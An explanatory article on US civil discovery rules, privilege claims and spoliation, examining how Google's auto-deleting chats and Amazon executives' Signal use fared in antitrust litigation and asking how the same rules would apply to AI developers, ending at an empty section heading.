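# Auto-deleted messages, privilege claims and lost evidence: how technology firms limit discovery, and whether AI developers could do the same

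## How discovery works and where evidence can be lost

Discovery is the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must give the other the relevant documents and testimony it holds. In the United States it is also one of the main ways outsiders learn what people inside a company knew, since most of the evidence is in the company's own email, chats and files. Disputes over discovery from large technology firms have centred on three practices: setting chats to delete themselves, routing business messages through lawyers so that the company can withhold them as legal advice, and losing evidence the company already had a duty to keep. AI developers hold the same kinds of records, and the courts, regulators, legislators and journalists who obtain them can use AI to read them. Whether the three practices would limit what these readers can learn depends first on the ordinary rules of evidence-gathering.

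Federal discovery rules start out broad. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Amendments to Federal Rules of Civil Procedure* (2015) allows a party to obtain any nonprivileged matter that is relevant to a claim or defence and "proportional to the needs of the case". Judges assess proportionality using factors that include the importance of the issues, the cost of the search and each side's access to the information. Judge Jeffrey Sutton explained in *Summary of Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules* (2014) that the drafters added the last factor after public comment because in some cases one side holds almost no information and the other holds vast amounts. They thought it proper for the side with more to carry more of the burden in those cases.

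### From the keyboard to the courtroom

If an engineer learns that a product has failed a test and tells a colleague in person, no document records the remark. An opponent can recover it only from somebody's memory, by questioning witnesses under oath in depositions. A side ordinarily gets only ten depositions, each limited to one day of at most seven hours. The drafters of the 2015 amendments considered cutting the number to five, but critics objected that parties would lose evidence they needed.

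If the engineer types the remark into a chat instead, a timer may erase it, as Google's internal chat did after 24 hours when its history setting was off. If the message survives, the company's own lawyers normally run the search for it. They choose the custodians (the people whose files they will search), the dates and the search terms, often after negotiating with the other side, and they won't find a message that falls outside those limits. Since 2015, a party that objects to a request has had to disclose whether it is withholding anything because of the objection, but it can do this by describing the limits of its search rather than listing each document it left out. An opponent may therefore learn which mailboxes the lawyers searched without learning anything about the others.

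The lawyers next read the search results, remove whatever they consider privileged, and send the rest to the other side, though perhaps not soon. A party has 30 days to respond to a request, and it must produce the documents by the date in the request or by another reasonable date that it names. The rule's drafters required a date because parties had been promising documents "in due course" without saying when. A message that arrives after its author's deposition is much less useful, because the other side can no longer easily ask the author what it meant.

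The opposing side cannot easily tell most of these losses apart. A privilege claim normally appears in a list of withheld documents, but when a remark was never written down, a chat was deleted or a mailbox was not searched, the opponent simply receives nothing. AI that reads millions of documents can find a revealing sentence that a team of lawyers would miss, but only in documents that someone wrote, kept and handed over. It may also detect a gap in the record and help a lawyer ask about it.

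### When the duty to preserve begins

Apart from record-keeping statutes for particular industries and kinds of record, a company has no general obligation to keep its messages for future opponents. The duty to preserve arises when the company reasonably anticipates litigation, which may be well before anyone files a complaint. A letter threatening suit or a serious accident can be enough. The drafters of the 2015 amendments tried to write the trigger, scope and duration of the duty into a rule but gave up. Sutton reported that they thought a detailed rule would not fit the range of cases in federal court and a general one would add little. Judges therefore look at how far a party was on notice that a suit was likely and that the information would be relevant. The drafters cautioned judges against hindsight, because the early signs of a dispute often reveal little about the eventual case.

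Once the duty to preserve evidence exists, the company needs a litigation hold, an instruction to stop deleting material that the case may need. Its lawyers identify the people likely to hold such material, known as custodians, and tell them what to keep. System administrators switch off automatic deletion on the relevant accounts and apps, and somebody checks that both steps were done. For chat, switching off automatic deletion is the most important step, because a memo asking employees to save relevant messages achieves little if each employee must remember to stop a deletion timer. A judge assessing a party's conduct counts the routine, good-faith operation of a computer system in the party's favour, but the party may have to interrupt that routine when litigation is in prospect.

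Government agencies can demand documents without suing anyone. Litigants can seek discovery from each other within the bounds of the claims they have pleaded, whereas an agency makes one-way demands under its own statute and may still be trying to find out whether it has a case. A judge becomes involved only if the recipient resists, as happened in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981). The Internal Revenue Service was examining the tax consequences of payments that a foreign subsidiary of Upjohn, a drug company, had made to officials abroad. In November 1976 it issued a summons for the files of the company's internal investigation. Upjohn refused to hand over the questionnaires and interview notes, and the following August the government petitioned a district court to enforce the summons. The U.S. Supreme Court held that a tax summons remains subject to the traditional privileges.

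Such a demand will often put the company on notice that litigation may follow, which triggers its duty to preserve evidence. But only a court can order the remedies for lost evidence in Rule 37(e), and an agency that lacks the evidence to bring a case may never be able to ask for them.

### Rule 37(e), question by question

Spoliation is the loss or destruction of evidence that a party had a duty to preserve. In federal court, Rule 37(e) governs the consequences when that evidence is electronic. The version in force since December 2015 sets a series of conditions, and an accusation can fail on any of them.

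*Was there a duty?* Rule 37(e) covers only information that the party should have preserved "in the anticipation or conduct of litigation". If a timer erased a chat before that duty arose, the court cannot order measures under the rule. Breaching another retention requirement, whether in a statute or the company's own policy, does not settle whether the duty existed, because such requirements often serve purposes unrelated to the lawsuit. A firm that has always deleted chats after a day will therefore have almost no old chats to preserve when it first anticipates a suit, and the rule gives its opponent no remedy for those already deleted.

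*Did the party take reasonable steps?* The drafters wrote that "reasonable steps" are enough and perfection is not necessary. A flooded computer room, a failed cloud service or a malicious attack may destroy files through no fault of the party, although a judge may want to know whether the party foresaw the risk and guarded against it. The party's resources and experience also matter. An individual with a phone gets more latitude than a corporation with a legal department, so a large technology firm will find it hard to claim that it didn't know how its own chat system works.

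*Can the evidence be restored or replaced?* The recipient of a message may still have a copy, or there may be one in a backup. A judge can order further discovery to find it, including from sources that would normally be too burdensome to search, and can decide who pays. The effort should match the apparent importance of the missing evidence. If the search succeeds, the court should order nothing more.

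*Did the loss cause prejudice?* If the evidence is gone for good, the judge asks how much its absence hurts the other side. Commenters on the draft pointed out that a party can hardly prove the importance of a message it has never seen, so the drafters assigned the burden of proof to neither side and left the judge to decide how to assess prejudice. A judge who finds prejudice may order measures "no greater than necessary to cure the prejudice", such as barring the party at fault from using certain evidence, or letting both sides tell the jury about the loss and argue over what the missing material probably contained. These measures may not include striking out that party's central claim or defence.

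The court may impose severe measures only if it finds that the party intended to deprive its opponent of the evidence. It may then presume that the lost information was unfavourable to that party (an adverse inference), tell the jury that it may or must presume so, dismiss the case, or enter judgment by default. The court need not make a separate finding of prejudice, because a party's destroying evidence to keep it from an opponent is good reason to think that the opponent would have wanted it. The judge may still choose a milder measure, and should if the lost material was relatively unimportant.

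Before 2015 the federal appeals courts disagreed about whether carelessness could justify an adverse inference. According to *Rule 37(e)* (2015), an article in the journal *Judicature*, the First, Second, Sixth and Ninth Circuits had all concluded that it could, as had the D.C. Circuit in at least one circumstance. The Second Circuit reasoned that an adverse inference restores the balance between the parties, and that whoever lost the evidence should bear the risk that it was damaging. The rule's drafters conceded that this had "some equitable appeal" but rejected it. Their main argument was that someone who destroys a document to keep it from an opponent probably believes it is harmful, but someone who loses a document by accident may have lost a helpful one. An adverse inference could then change the outcome of a trial in a way that the document itself never would have. The drafters also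 worried about cost, because organisations had described spending millions of dollars to preserve data for lawsuits that might never come, out of fear that a judge would later call some loss negligent.

The result, as Thomas Allman put it in *The Ubiquitous Role of the Specific "Intent to Deprive" Requirement* (2024), is a single uniform standard. It is also strict. In *Fowler v. Tenth Planet, Inc*, a judge in the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland noted that even grossly negligent behaviour is not enough for the severe measures. Older case law still governs paper and other tangible evidence. The argument for the standard is logically sound, but the standard is hard to apply in practice because the party that lost the messages usually also holds the best evidence of why it lost them. A company that deliberately delayed switching off an auto-delete timer may leave records very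 similar to those of a company that was merely slow.

### Attorney-client privilege

Rule 37(e) concerns evidence that no longer exists, but attorney-client privilege lets a company withhold relevant messages it still has. The privilege protects communications between a client and a lawyer that they kept confidential and that were made to obtain or give legal advice. Sharing a communication with outsiders generally forfeits the protection.

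A corporation's attorney-client privilege depends on which employees count as the client. The appeals court in Upjohn's case had limited it to the senior people who would act on the lawyer's advice. It feared that a wider privilege would encourage top managers to ignore unpleasant facts and would create too broad a "zone of silence". The U.S. Supreme Court reversed, reasoning that junior employees can get a corporation into serious legal trouble and that a lawyer who cannot hear from them in confidence cannot give sound advice. The privilege therefore covered foreign managers' written answers to a questionnaire from Upjohn's general counsel.

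It did not make the payments themselves secret, because privilege protects communications and leaves the underlying facts open to discovery. People still get this wrong. In *Upjohn's Potentially Ambiguous Statement Leads Another Litigant Astray* (2025), the law firm McGuireWoods described a former deputy sheriff in Colorado who cited the distinction when seeking the notes of the county lawyer who had investigated her complaint. An opponent may ask a witness what happened, but that does not entitle the opponent to ask what the witness told the lawyer about it.

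Privilege is harder to judge when a message has two purposes. Company lawyers often give business advice as well as legal advice, and one email may ask for both. In the Ninth Circuit's *In re Grand Jury* (2022), a company and a law firm had withheld communications about tax from a criminal investigation. The judges held that a message with two purposes is privileged only if its primary purpose was to give or receive legal advice. The company and the law firm had asked for the looser test used for the separate protection of lawyers' trial preparation, which requires only that a document exist because of anticipated litigation. The judges refused, partly because that test would give companies an incentive "to add layers of lawyers to every business decision".

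Copying a lawyer on an email does not by itself make the email privileged. Privilege depends on why the message was sent, and copying a lawyer on a product launch plan does not change the plan's purpose. A label does not guarantee privilege either. The law firm Dechert advised company lawyers to mark legal messages as written for the purposes of legal advice, adding that the practice is "not foolproof" but makes a court more likely to accept the claim. Honest labels help a judge separate legal advice from business discussion, but a false label is easy to add, and the opponent must spend time and money to contest it.

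Courts still differ somewhat on close cases, so a company may fare better in one court than in another. The D.C. Circuit, in a case about a company's internal investigation, held that a communication can be privileged if legal advice was *one of* its significant purposes, since it may be impossible to rank two purposes that overlap. The Ninth Circuit saw merit in this test but left the question open, observing that the looser wording would change the outcome only in truly close cases. The Supreme Court agreed to hear the dispute but dismissed it on January 23, 2023 without deciding it, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig reported in *‘If It Ain’t Broke, Don’t Fix It’*.

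A party that withholds documents as privileged must describe them in a way that "allows other parties to assess the claim", according to the rule quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Federal Rules Changes Run the Gamut. Practitioners Must Take Note*. The rules do not require a privilege log, but Arnold & Porter's *New Privilege Log Rules Are Here* (2025) calls logs the primary way of complying. A log typically lists each document's date, author, recipients and general subject, and the ground for withholding it. Because the party claiming the privilege writes the description, the log cannot show whether a message really sought legal advice. An opponent who doubts an entry can ask a judge to rule on it, and the judge may read the document in private, but a log that arrives just before discovery closes leaves very little time for this. Since December 2025, amendments adopted by the U.S. Supreme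 Court (2025) have required the parties to discuss the timing and method of these descriptions when they first plan discovery.

Under the crime-fraud exception, even a genuine request for legal advice loses its protection if the client made it to further a crime or fraud, for example to carry out or conceal a continuing fraud. A client who tells a lawyer about a past fraud and asks how to defend against the charge keeps the privilege. In the tax investigation before the Ninth Circuit, the trial judge had relied partly on the exception in ordering the company and its law firm to produce documents.

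### A deleted chat about a copied email

The following invented case involves both sets of rules. On 1 March, a customer's lawyer writes to a chatbot developer, threatening to sue over harmful advice the chatbot gave. On 10 March, the developer's safety manager emails the head of product, copying the company's lawyer. The manager reports that a new filter has failed 40 of 500 tests and asks whether Friday's release should go ahead. The manager then tells an engineer in a chat that the lawyer is on the email only to keep it out of court and that the release should wait. The chat is set to delete itself after 24 hours, and it is gone by the evening of 11 March.

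The letter of 1 March started the duty to preserve. If it had arrived on 20 March, with no earlier warning, Rule 37(e) would not apply to the chat. The company had nine days to switch off the manager's timer, and if it did nothing, a judge would probably find that it failed to take reasonable steps. The test report can supply the lost figure of 40 failures. The engineer may remember the rest, but sworn testimony months later is a poor substitute for the manager's own words about the release. A judge who found prejudice could let the jury hear that the chat existed and what it probably contained. To get an adverse inference, the customer would need more, such as proof that the manager had received a hold notice and moved to the chat because of it. Even then, the judge would have to decide whether the manager's intent was also the company's.

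The email still exists, and the company lists it in its privilege log as a request for legal advice. The claim is weak because the manager was asking the head of product a business question, whether to release on Friday. If the email had also asked the lawyer whether the company must warn its customers, that passage would probably be privileged and the company could black it out, but the test results would still be discoverable through the report and witnesses. The crime-fraud exception would matter only if the company had, for example, used the lawyer's help to draft a safety statement it knew to be false. The customer would want to defeat the privilege claim by showing why the manager copied the lawyer, but the deleted chat was the only written evidence of that.

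## Court findings on Google's deleted chats

The safety manager's chat in that invented case was deleted because nobody switched off a 24-hour timer. Google used the same timer for much of its internal chat from 2008 until February 2023, including years when it expected or was already fighting antitrust suits. Three federal judges later examined the deletions: James Donato in San Francisco, in the litigation over Google's app shop, the Play Store; Amit Mehta in Washington, in the government's search case; and Leonie Brinkema in Virginia, in the government's advertising technology case. Google lost all three cases, and all three judges harshly criticised it over the chats, but only Donato imposed a penalty.

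### How the chats disappeared

On 16 September 2008 Kent Walker, then Google's general counsel, sent employees a memo about the risks of putting things in writing. U.S. Department of Justice lawyers showed it to the court at the end of the search trial. Walker warned that "anything you write can become subject to review in legal discovery" and that opponents might take it out of context. He added that Google had to review millions of pages of employees' messages for lawsuits and regulators. The company would therefore make "off the record" the default in Google Talk, its chat program, to "help avoid inadvertent retention of instant messages". Employees called the setting "Vegas mode", according to a complaint that the American Economic Liberties Project (2024), an advocacy group, sent to the State Bar of California.

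Later versions of the program had a button that turned message history on or off. Google's *Defendants’ Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion for Sanctions* (2022), a brief in the Play Store litigation, explains that history was off by default for one-to-one chats and some group chats, and that the system kept those messages for 24 hours. With history on, it kept them for 30 days to 18 months. One kind of group chat, the threaded room, always had history on. Employees could press the button at any time, but the U.S. Department of Justice's *Memorandum in Support of the United States’ Motion for Sanctions Against Google* (2023) notes that turning history on partway through a conversation saved only the messages that followed.

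A litigation hold did not change the default. Once an employee was on hold, the system automatically kept their email and any history-on chats for as long as the case lasted, but history-off chats were still deleted after a day. To save one, the employee had to realise it was relevant to the lawsuit and turn history on for that chat in time. Google's written policy told employees on hold not to "manually delete" relevant chats, but history-off chats were deleted automatically.

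In March 2023, Judge Donato found that about 360 people were under a litigation hold in the Play Store cases, about 40 of them custodians. He also found that Google could have preserved all of their chats but chose not to without working out the cost. Preserving them would not have been difficult. The Justice Department cited a 2015 Google launch document advertising a feature that let business customers' administrators lock the chat history setting so that employees could not change it.

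Some employees used the default deliberately. *Google Discovery Violations in United States v. Google (Ad Tech)*, by the economist Benjamin Edelman (2025), collects examples from the plaintiffs' filings. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, asked one group, "can we change the setting of this group to history off". On its own, that could reflect an ordinary wish for privacy. But Danielle Romain gave a reason for keeping history off in a discussion that was getting into legal and competitive matters: "when history is on, it's discoverable". In January 2020, Chetna Bindra proposed a history-off thread on ad targeting "without Nitish". According to the plaintiffs, Bindra was already under a litigation hold and left out Nitish Korula because Korula was under one too.

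Google's "Communicate with Care" training programme, which also covered the use of lawyers, included an exercise about a colleague who was about to send a late-night email complaining that a new product kept crashing. The training recommended chatting "off the record" instead. The trainers called this better than email "but not without risk", because a participant could still copy and save the chat.

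### Google's defence

Google's lawyers argued first that chat was a poor place to look for evidence. Several executives testified that they used it to arrange meetings and make quick checks. Mike Marchak, a director in the Play business, said that staff generally used it for things like "quick updates for a meeting". Serious business was done by email, which Google preserved automatically. The company had handed over 3.1 million documents, totaling 21 million pages, in the Play Store litigation. A Google spokesperson quoted in MediaPost's *DOJ Urges Judge To Sanction Google* said it had produced more than 4 million in the search case. Google's lawyers could also quote Donato, who had said in May 2022 that chats seemed "the tail on the dog" compared with email, memos and documents.

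The surviving chats appear to support this, but they may not be representative. Google had collected over 176,000 chats from its custodians and found 3,084 of them relevant, or about one in 57. These were chats with history on. If employees turned history off when a subject became sensitive, the surviving chats would be less likely to be relevant than the missing ones, and the court could learn little from the ratio about what Google had deleted.

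Google also argued that it had met its legal duty, because a company may delete routine messages on a schedule and Rule 37(e) requires only reasonable steps to preserve evidence. Google sent its hold notices in September 2020, shortly after the Play Store suits began, and followed them with four reminders and three updates, all with instructions about chat. Its lawyers contrasted this with an earlier case in which Samsung could foresee a lawsuit but for seven months sent notices to only a handful of employees. They said the plaintiffs wanted companies to keep every chat of every custodian, relevant or not, and could cite no case that required this. Google had offered to show the plaintiffs its hold notices if doing so did not waive privilege, but they had refused. The states among the plaintiffs had also refused to say how they preserved their own messages.

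The same facts supported Google's argument on intent. Its lawyers suggested that a company trying to destroy evidence would not keep reminding employees to preserve it. The 2008 memo was also almost twelve years old when Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*, sued over the Play Store in August 2020. The severe measures in Rule 37(e) require an intent to deprive a particular opponent of evidence in a particular case, which is not obviously the same as a general wish to leave less material for future opponents. This is a serious argument about the memo, but it is less persuasive about Google's decision to leave the default unchanged after the duty to preserve arose.

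MLex's *Google opposes sanctions motion in monopoly case* reported that in the search case Google also argued that the government had known about the default, because Google had disclosed it to the Justice Department and the states. Google said they had not shown that the deleted chats would alter the case. The claim that the government knew also has some merit. Google sold the same chat program, with the same 24-hour limit, to other companies. A retention policy it gave the department in November 2019 stated how long it kept "on the record" chats, and a careful reader might have asked what happened to the rest.

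But when the U.S. Department of Justice asked what Google was doing to preserve electronic evidence, Google replied that it had put a legal hold in place and that the hold "suspends auto-deletion". Neither that reply nor the policies attached to it mentioned a 24-hour limit. An investigator who has been told that deletion has stopped has little reason to look for signs that it continues. In a later brief, department lawyers wrote that Google did not disclose its chat policy until January 2023.

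In that case, the government used Google's own privilege log to argue that the duty to preserve evidence began in mid-2019. Google had withheld certain documents from May 2019 onwards as "compiled in connection with ongoing DOJ investigation", and an email of 3 June 2019 as a request for legal advice about a potential investigation. Having claimed protection because it expected the government's attention, Google could not easily maintain that it had not expected a lawsuit. It continued to delete history-off chats for more than three and a half years after mid-2019.

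### Three judges, one sanction

| | Play Store | Search | Advertising technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decided liability | A jury, with Judge Donato presiding | Judge Mehta | Judge Brinkema |
| What the plaintiffs wanted | An adverse inference instruction; Epic eventually sought a mandatory one | Presumptions about the chats, Google's reasons and its intent | A presumption about the chats, limits on testimony and a public reprimand |
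| What the judge concluded | Google intentionally failed to preserve chats | The failure might warrant a sanction | The conduct "may well be sanctionable" |
| What the judge ordered | Payment of legal fees and a permissive instruction | No sanction | No sanction |

Donato went furthest, although he initially considered chats a minor source. He heard witnesses about the chats in January 2023. Edelman's *Google Discovery Violations in Epic Games v. Google* quotes him as saying there was "little doubt" that the chats could have contained relevant evidence, and that Google had left their preservation "to the discretion of each individual who received a hold notice". In February he ordered Google to search its preserved chats, and deleted chats that temporarily remained in backup files, for phrases such as "off the record" and "history off".

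In his written findings in March, Donato concluded that Google had intended to keep the chats from being used in litigation, which met the strictest test in Rule 37(e). The hold notices did not excuse Google, because it had never checked whether anyone followed the instructions about chat, and the evidence indicated that many people had not. Donato was also angry that Google had not been candid with him. In October 2020 it had assured him that it had taken appropriate steps to preserve evidence, without mentioning the timer. It later claimed that it could not change the history setting for individual custodians, which he found to be untrue. He wrote that if Google thought keeping chats would be too expensive, it could have raised the matter with him and the plaintiffs at the outset.

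He ordered Google to pay the plaintiffs' legal fees for the dispute but postponed any other sanction until he had seen the rest of the evidence. He recognised that the plaintiffs could hardly prove the contents of messages Google had deleted. Even so, he wanted a penalty proportionate to the wrong and did not intend to let the lost chats decide the case.

The other Play Store plaintiffs settled, and Epic went to trial before a jury of nine in November 2023. Google had asked Donato at the last moment to decide the case without a jury, but he held that Google had already consented to one, according to his post-trial ruling (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2024). Walker suggested in his testimony that Google had treated chat differently from email because people used the two differently. Donato replied that Pichai's testimony had refuted the idea that chats were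 not for business, according to The Verge's *Judge James Donato rejects Google’s assertion* (2023).

Epic had proposed in September that jurors be allowed to draw an adverse inference. After Walker's testimony, it asked Donato to order them to draw one, reported Sean Hollister, who covered the trial for The Verge. Donato kept the inference optional. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Final Jury Instructions for Epic Trial* (2023), he told jurors that they had seen evidence that Google deleted chats to prevent their use in litigation. They could infer that the messages contained evidence that "would have been unfavorable to Google in this case". He did not tell them that he had already found that Google had this intent. The instruction was two sentences long in a 55-page document. The jury found for Epic on 11 December, but jurors do not explain their verdicts,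 so nobody knows whether they drew the inference or needed it. Donato thought the case against Google had grown stronger at trial. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Epic Games, Inc. v. Google LLC*, his ruling upholding the verdict, he described a widespread understanding within Google that employees should discuss sensitive topics "in a way that evaded preservation".

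In the search case, the government first asked Mehta in February 2023 to find that Google had broken Rule 37(e) and to hold a hearing on sanctions. By closing argument in May 2024, the U.S. Department of Justice (2024) was treating three of the rule's conditions as uncontested, namely that Google had failed to preserve chats, had failed to take reasonable steps, and could not recover what it had deleted. Prejudice and intent remained to be decided. The department asked Mehta to presume that the lost chats were unfavourable to Google on the purpose and effect of its contracts, that Google's justifications were pretexts, and that Google had meant to maintain its monopoly. It also asked him to bar Google from citing a lack of evidence as proof that none had existed.

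Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in search, and decided he could do so without ruling on its handling of evidence. He was still "taken aback" by how far Google went to avoid leaving written records for regulators and opponents, according to New India Abroad's *In landmark Google ruling, a warning to companies about preserving evidence*. He wrote that Google had trained its employees "rather effectively" not to create bad evidence. He warned that any company leaving its employees to identify and save relevant messages does so at its own risk, and that Google might not be so lucky next time. His warning implies that relying on hold notices alone is imprudent, but he did not have to settle whether the government should have known about the timer.

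The plaintiffs in the advertising technology case filed their motion in August 2024, shortly before trial. They asked Brinkema to presume that the deleted chats were unfavourable to Google, to bar witnesses who had taken part in the deletion from testifying in Google's favour on matters such as intent, and to reprimand the company publicly. Google replied that the motion came too late and that the plaintiffs had failed to show by clear and convincing evidence that it specifically meant to deprive them of evidence. It denied that they had shown any prejudice, or even that it had lost relevant chats.

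At a hearing that month, Brinkema called the Walker memo an "incredible smoking gun". In the invented case of the chatbot developer, the judge had to decide whether one manager's intent was also the company's. That question is much easier for Google, because its general counsel had set the history-off default for the whole company and put the reason in writing. The default mattered so much, Brinkema explained, because with history on, an employee who wanted to get rid of a chat would have had to delete it, and the government could have asked why. With history off, she said, "everything is deleted unless it's saved", so a deleted chat that someone wanted to hide looks the same as any other.

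In April 2025 she found Google liable for monopolising two advertising technology markets. She wrote that Google's "systematic disregard of the evidentiary rules regarding spoliation of evidence" might well be sanctionable. Edelman's *Google Discovery Violations in In re Google Digital Advertising Antitrust Litigation* quotes those words from a later filing. She imposed no sanction at that stage because the testimony and the documents Google had kept were enough to prove liability.

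Much of the difference in outcome came from procedure. Donato had to tell the jury how it could treat the missing chats before it reached a verdict. Mehta and Brinkema decided the facts themselves, so they could weigh the surviving evidence first and then consider whether an inference against Google would change the result. In both cases it would not have. A judge sitting without a jury can also respond informally, as Brinkema did when she warned at the hearing that the record created "a very serious problem" for Google's credibility on intent. That concern may have influenced how she heard the witnesses, though the warning was not a formal sanction.

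### After the rulings

Google changed the setting while the first dispute was still under way. On 8 February 2023, about four weeks after Donato's hearing and two days before the date on the government's motion in the search case, it told the Justice Department that it would permanently turn on chat history. Epic's lawyer later suggested to Walker that Google had reversed itself because it "got caught". Walker answered that the change came "after we found that employees hadn't been following the directions we'd given". His answer is hard to reconcile with Google's argument three months before the change that its hold instructions were a reasonable way to preserve chats.

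The Ninth Circuit upheld Epic's verdict in July 2025, in an appeal that centred on market definition, the right to a jury and Donato's injunction. The deleted chats remained an issue in other courts. Texas and other states, which sued Google over advertising technology in 2020, accused it of destroying millions of messages. PPC Land's *Google faces sanctions motion over systematic deletion of chat messages* described their motion, which complained, among other things, about Google's use of holds for 61 of its 202 custodians. If Google put some of those people on hold late, as the federal plaintiffs in Virginia also alleged, then until that point they had not even been told to save relevant chats.

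Private plaintiffs brought similar advertising claims before Judge P. Kevin Castel in New York. On 30 May 2025 advertisers asked him for an adverse inference, arguing that Google's spoliation and misuse of privilege had deprived them of material for their case, according to MLex's *Advertisers ask US judge to place adverse inference on Google* (2025). Five months later, Castel held that Google could not relitigate the points it had lost before Brinkema. DLA Piper's *New York federal court applies broad preclusive effect* (2025) reported that he therefore treated it as established that Google had monopolised the markets for publisher ad servers and ad exchanges and had illegally tied the two products together. The SDNY Blog noted that he also had to consider whether it was fair to bind Google to findings from another case. The ruling gave the advertisers much of what an adverse inference might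 have helped them prove, which suggests that missing evidence may matter less once a company has lost in another court on the evidence that survived.

The pressure on individuals has come mostly from outside the courts. In October 2024 three advocacy groups asked the State Bar of California to investigate Walker, accusing him of directing companywide destruction of evidence (American Economic Liberties Project, *Advocates Urge CA State Bar to Hold Google Counsel Walker Accountable*, 2024). The Project's *Amid New Complaints from State AGs and Federal Judges* (2025) describes a second letter that repeated the request and updated the list of court cases. Google has denied mishandling evidence. The judges' findings about the company do not establish whether a particular lawyer broke a rule of professional conduct. Walker's memo was lawful advice if Google had no duty to preserve chats when he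 wrote it, so a disciplinary case would probably need to show what he did, or failed to do, once the lawsuits were expected.

### What the missing chats might have changed

Some evidence suggests that the deleted chats contained business discussions. The plaintiffs in the advertising technology case compared what Google produced before and after it stopped the timer. For at least two trial witnesses, Nirmal Jayaram and George Levitte, the volume of substantive chats rose eightfold. Two witnesses are a small sample, picked by one side, and people may have been busier or changed their habits. Still, an increase that large is hard to explain if people used the program mainly to arrange meetings. It also supports Brinkema's concern about what the government had lost, although it does not show whether the earlier messages would have hurt Google, helped it or only repeated what was in the email.

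Google's defeats do not answer that question either, because they show only that the plaintiffs had enough evidence to win without the chats. After a finding of liability, a judge must still decide how far the remedy should go, and evidence about what executives thought their contracts were achieving could affect that decision.

In the search case, Mehta refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser, reasoning in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) on remedies that Google had not used Chrome to impose the illegal restraints. He instead ordered limits on Google's conduct and a technical committee to help enforce them. In August 2026 the U.S. Department of Justice (2026) and Google were still negotiating the working terms for the committee's members and staff.

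One of the lost conversations was about Chrome. Prabhakar Raghavan, who ran Google Search, wrote in April 2019 that he and two colleagues, Ben Gomes and Hiroshi Lockheimer, had used "a 'history off' chat" to discuss "how Chrome has affected our query volume". The government had expected all three men to be witnesses. The chat might have strengthened its argument for a sale of Chrome, or it might have contained figures that were available elsewhere. Google may not have broken any rule by not keeping the chat, because the government itself said the duty to preserve evidence began in mid-2019, after the conversation took place.

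## Court findings on auto-deleting apps at Amazon and other firms

Google ran its own chat program and could have stopped the 24-hour deletion timer for every employee under a legal hold. Amazon's executives used Signal, a third-party encrypted messaging app, on their phones. Amazon could not change the app's settings centrally and had no server from which to recover messages. Deleted Signal messages became an issue in the antitrust case that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and a group of states brought against Amazon in Seattle. By May 2026 the judge had concluded that Amazon had probably destroyed some evidence, but he had not yet penalised it.

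### What the timer erases

Anyone in a Signal conversation can switch on disappearing messages and choose how long each message will last. The setting applies only to later messages and stays on until someone turns it off. Each new message shows a countdown, and when it ends the app deletes the message from the phone's storage. Signal keeps messages only on the participants' devices, so the sender and the recipient both lose their copies and no server holds another. Unless someone took a screenshot, only the participants' memories remain, so there are few places to look if a court orders a search for a replacement, as Rule 37(e) allows.

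Whenever a participant turns the timer on or off, or changes its length, the app records the change in the conversation. The FTC's *Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Production of Documents Related to Spoliation* (2024) called these notices "breadcrumbs". If two executives set a one-day timer on a Monday and switch it off that Friday, an investigator with either phone can see a week later who was talking, when they began deleting messages and when they stopped. The notices do not show how many messages the executives exchanged or what they discussed.

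Even these traces disappear if someone deletes the app. Carlo Bertucci, a vice president at Amazon, deleted Signal and all its stored messages from his phone after receiving a notice to preserve documents, according to the FTC's *Plaintiffs’ Reply in Support of Motion to Compel Documents Related to Spoliation* (2024).

### Amazon's executives on Signal

In the lawsuit, the FTC says that when sellers offer lower prices on other websites, Amazon removes their offers from the Buy Box, a product-page feature that sellers depend on for sales. The FTC also says that Amazon's pricing rules cost American consumers more than $11 billion a year. Amazon says the rules protect customers' trust.

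In a letter on 17 June 2019, the FTC told Amazon that it was investigating possible anticompetitive conduct in online retail and instructed the company to stop destroying relevant material, including electronic correspondence. Amazon's executives had begun using Signal in April 2019. Amazon sent its first hold notices on 2 July and eventually sent them to about 400 employees. Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder and its chief executive at the time, did not receive one for this investigation until 13 April 2020. He was a heavy user of Signal and had told others to use it.

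Amazon's lawyers began interviewing custodians in the summer of 2020, and the company says they learned only then that some custodians used Signal for work. David Zapolsky, Amazon's general counsel, had been using it with other executives since April 2019. Amazon sent its senior leaders guidance on secure messaging in October 2020 and issued instructions for turning off Signal's auto-delete timer in August 2021.

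The FTC concluded that Amazon probably took more than 15 months after the June 2019 letter to properly tell its staff to keep Signal messages. The FTC had to infer this from the dates, because Amazon withheld the text of its hold notices as privileged. An earlier notice might have mentioned messaging apps. One executive, Jeff Blackburn, testified that he had not understood the notices to cover Signal, though Amazon pointed out that he was on sabbatical when it sent several of them.

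The deletions continued after the guidance. Executives were still using disappearing messages in May 2022, when Amazon's log of Signal use ends. To preserve the remaining messages, the company's contractors had scrolled through conversations on executives' phones and photographed the screens. They took more than 2,900 screenshots, which showed over 300 instances of someone turning on disappearing messages or changing the timer after Amazon knew of the investigation. This is good evidence that the practice was common and persistent. But it doesn't establish how much Amazon lost, because turning the feature on once could have erased a single message or a month of them, and some of the changes may have lengthened the timer.

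The timing of some changes looks suspicious. In September 2019 Amazon's legal department emailed senior leaders with a subject line about "Congressional and FTC investigations". Two days later Bertucci and Peter Krawiec, a senior vice president, started a Signal conversation and immediately turned on disappearing messages. In August 2020 Bertucci sent Krawiec a news article about antitrust enforcement against technology companies, and Krawiec turned the feature on. Amazon answered that both men worked on acquisitions, that neither had received a hold notice for this investigation by September 2019, and that the email concerned something else. The FTC could not check the last point because Amazon had withheld the entire email as privileged. Whether or not that claim was sound, it kept investigators from evidence that might have explained a deleted chat. This reverses the invented case of the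 chatbot developer, in which deleting a chat protected a weak privilege claim.

Amazon told the FTC's investigators about its use of Signal on 4 March 2022, six days before *The Wall Street Journal* reported it. Three weeks before telling the investigators, Amazon had told the FTC staff reviewing its purchase of the film studio MGM.

### The case for disappearing messages

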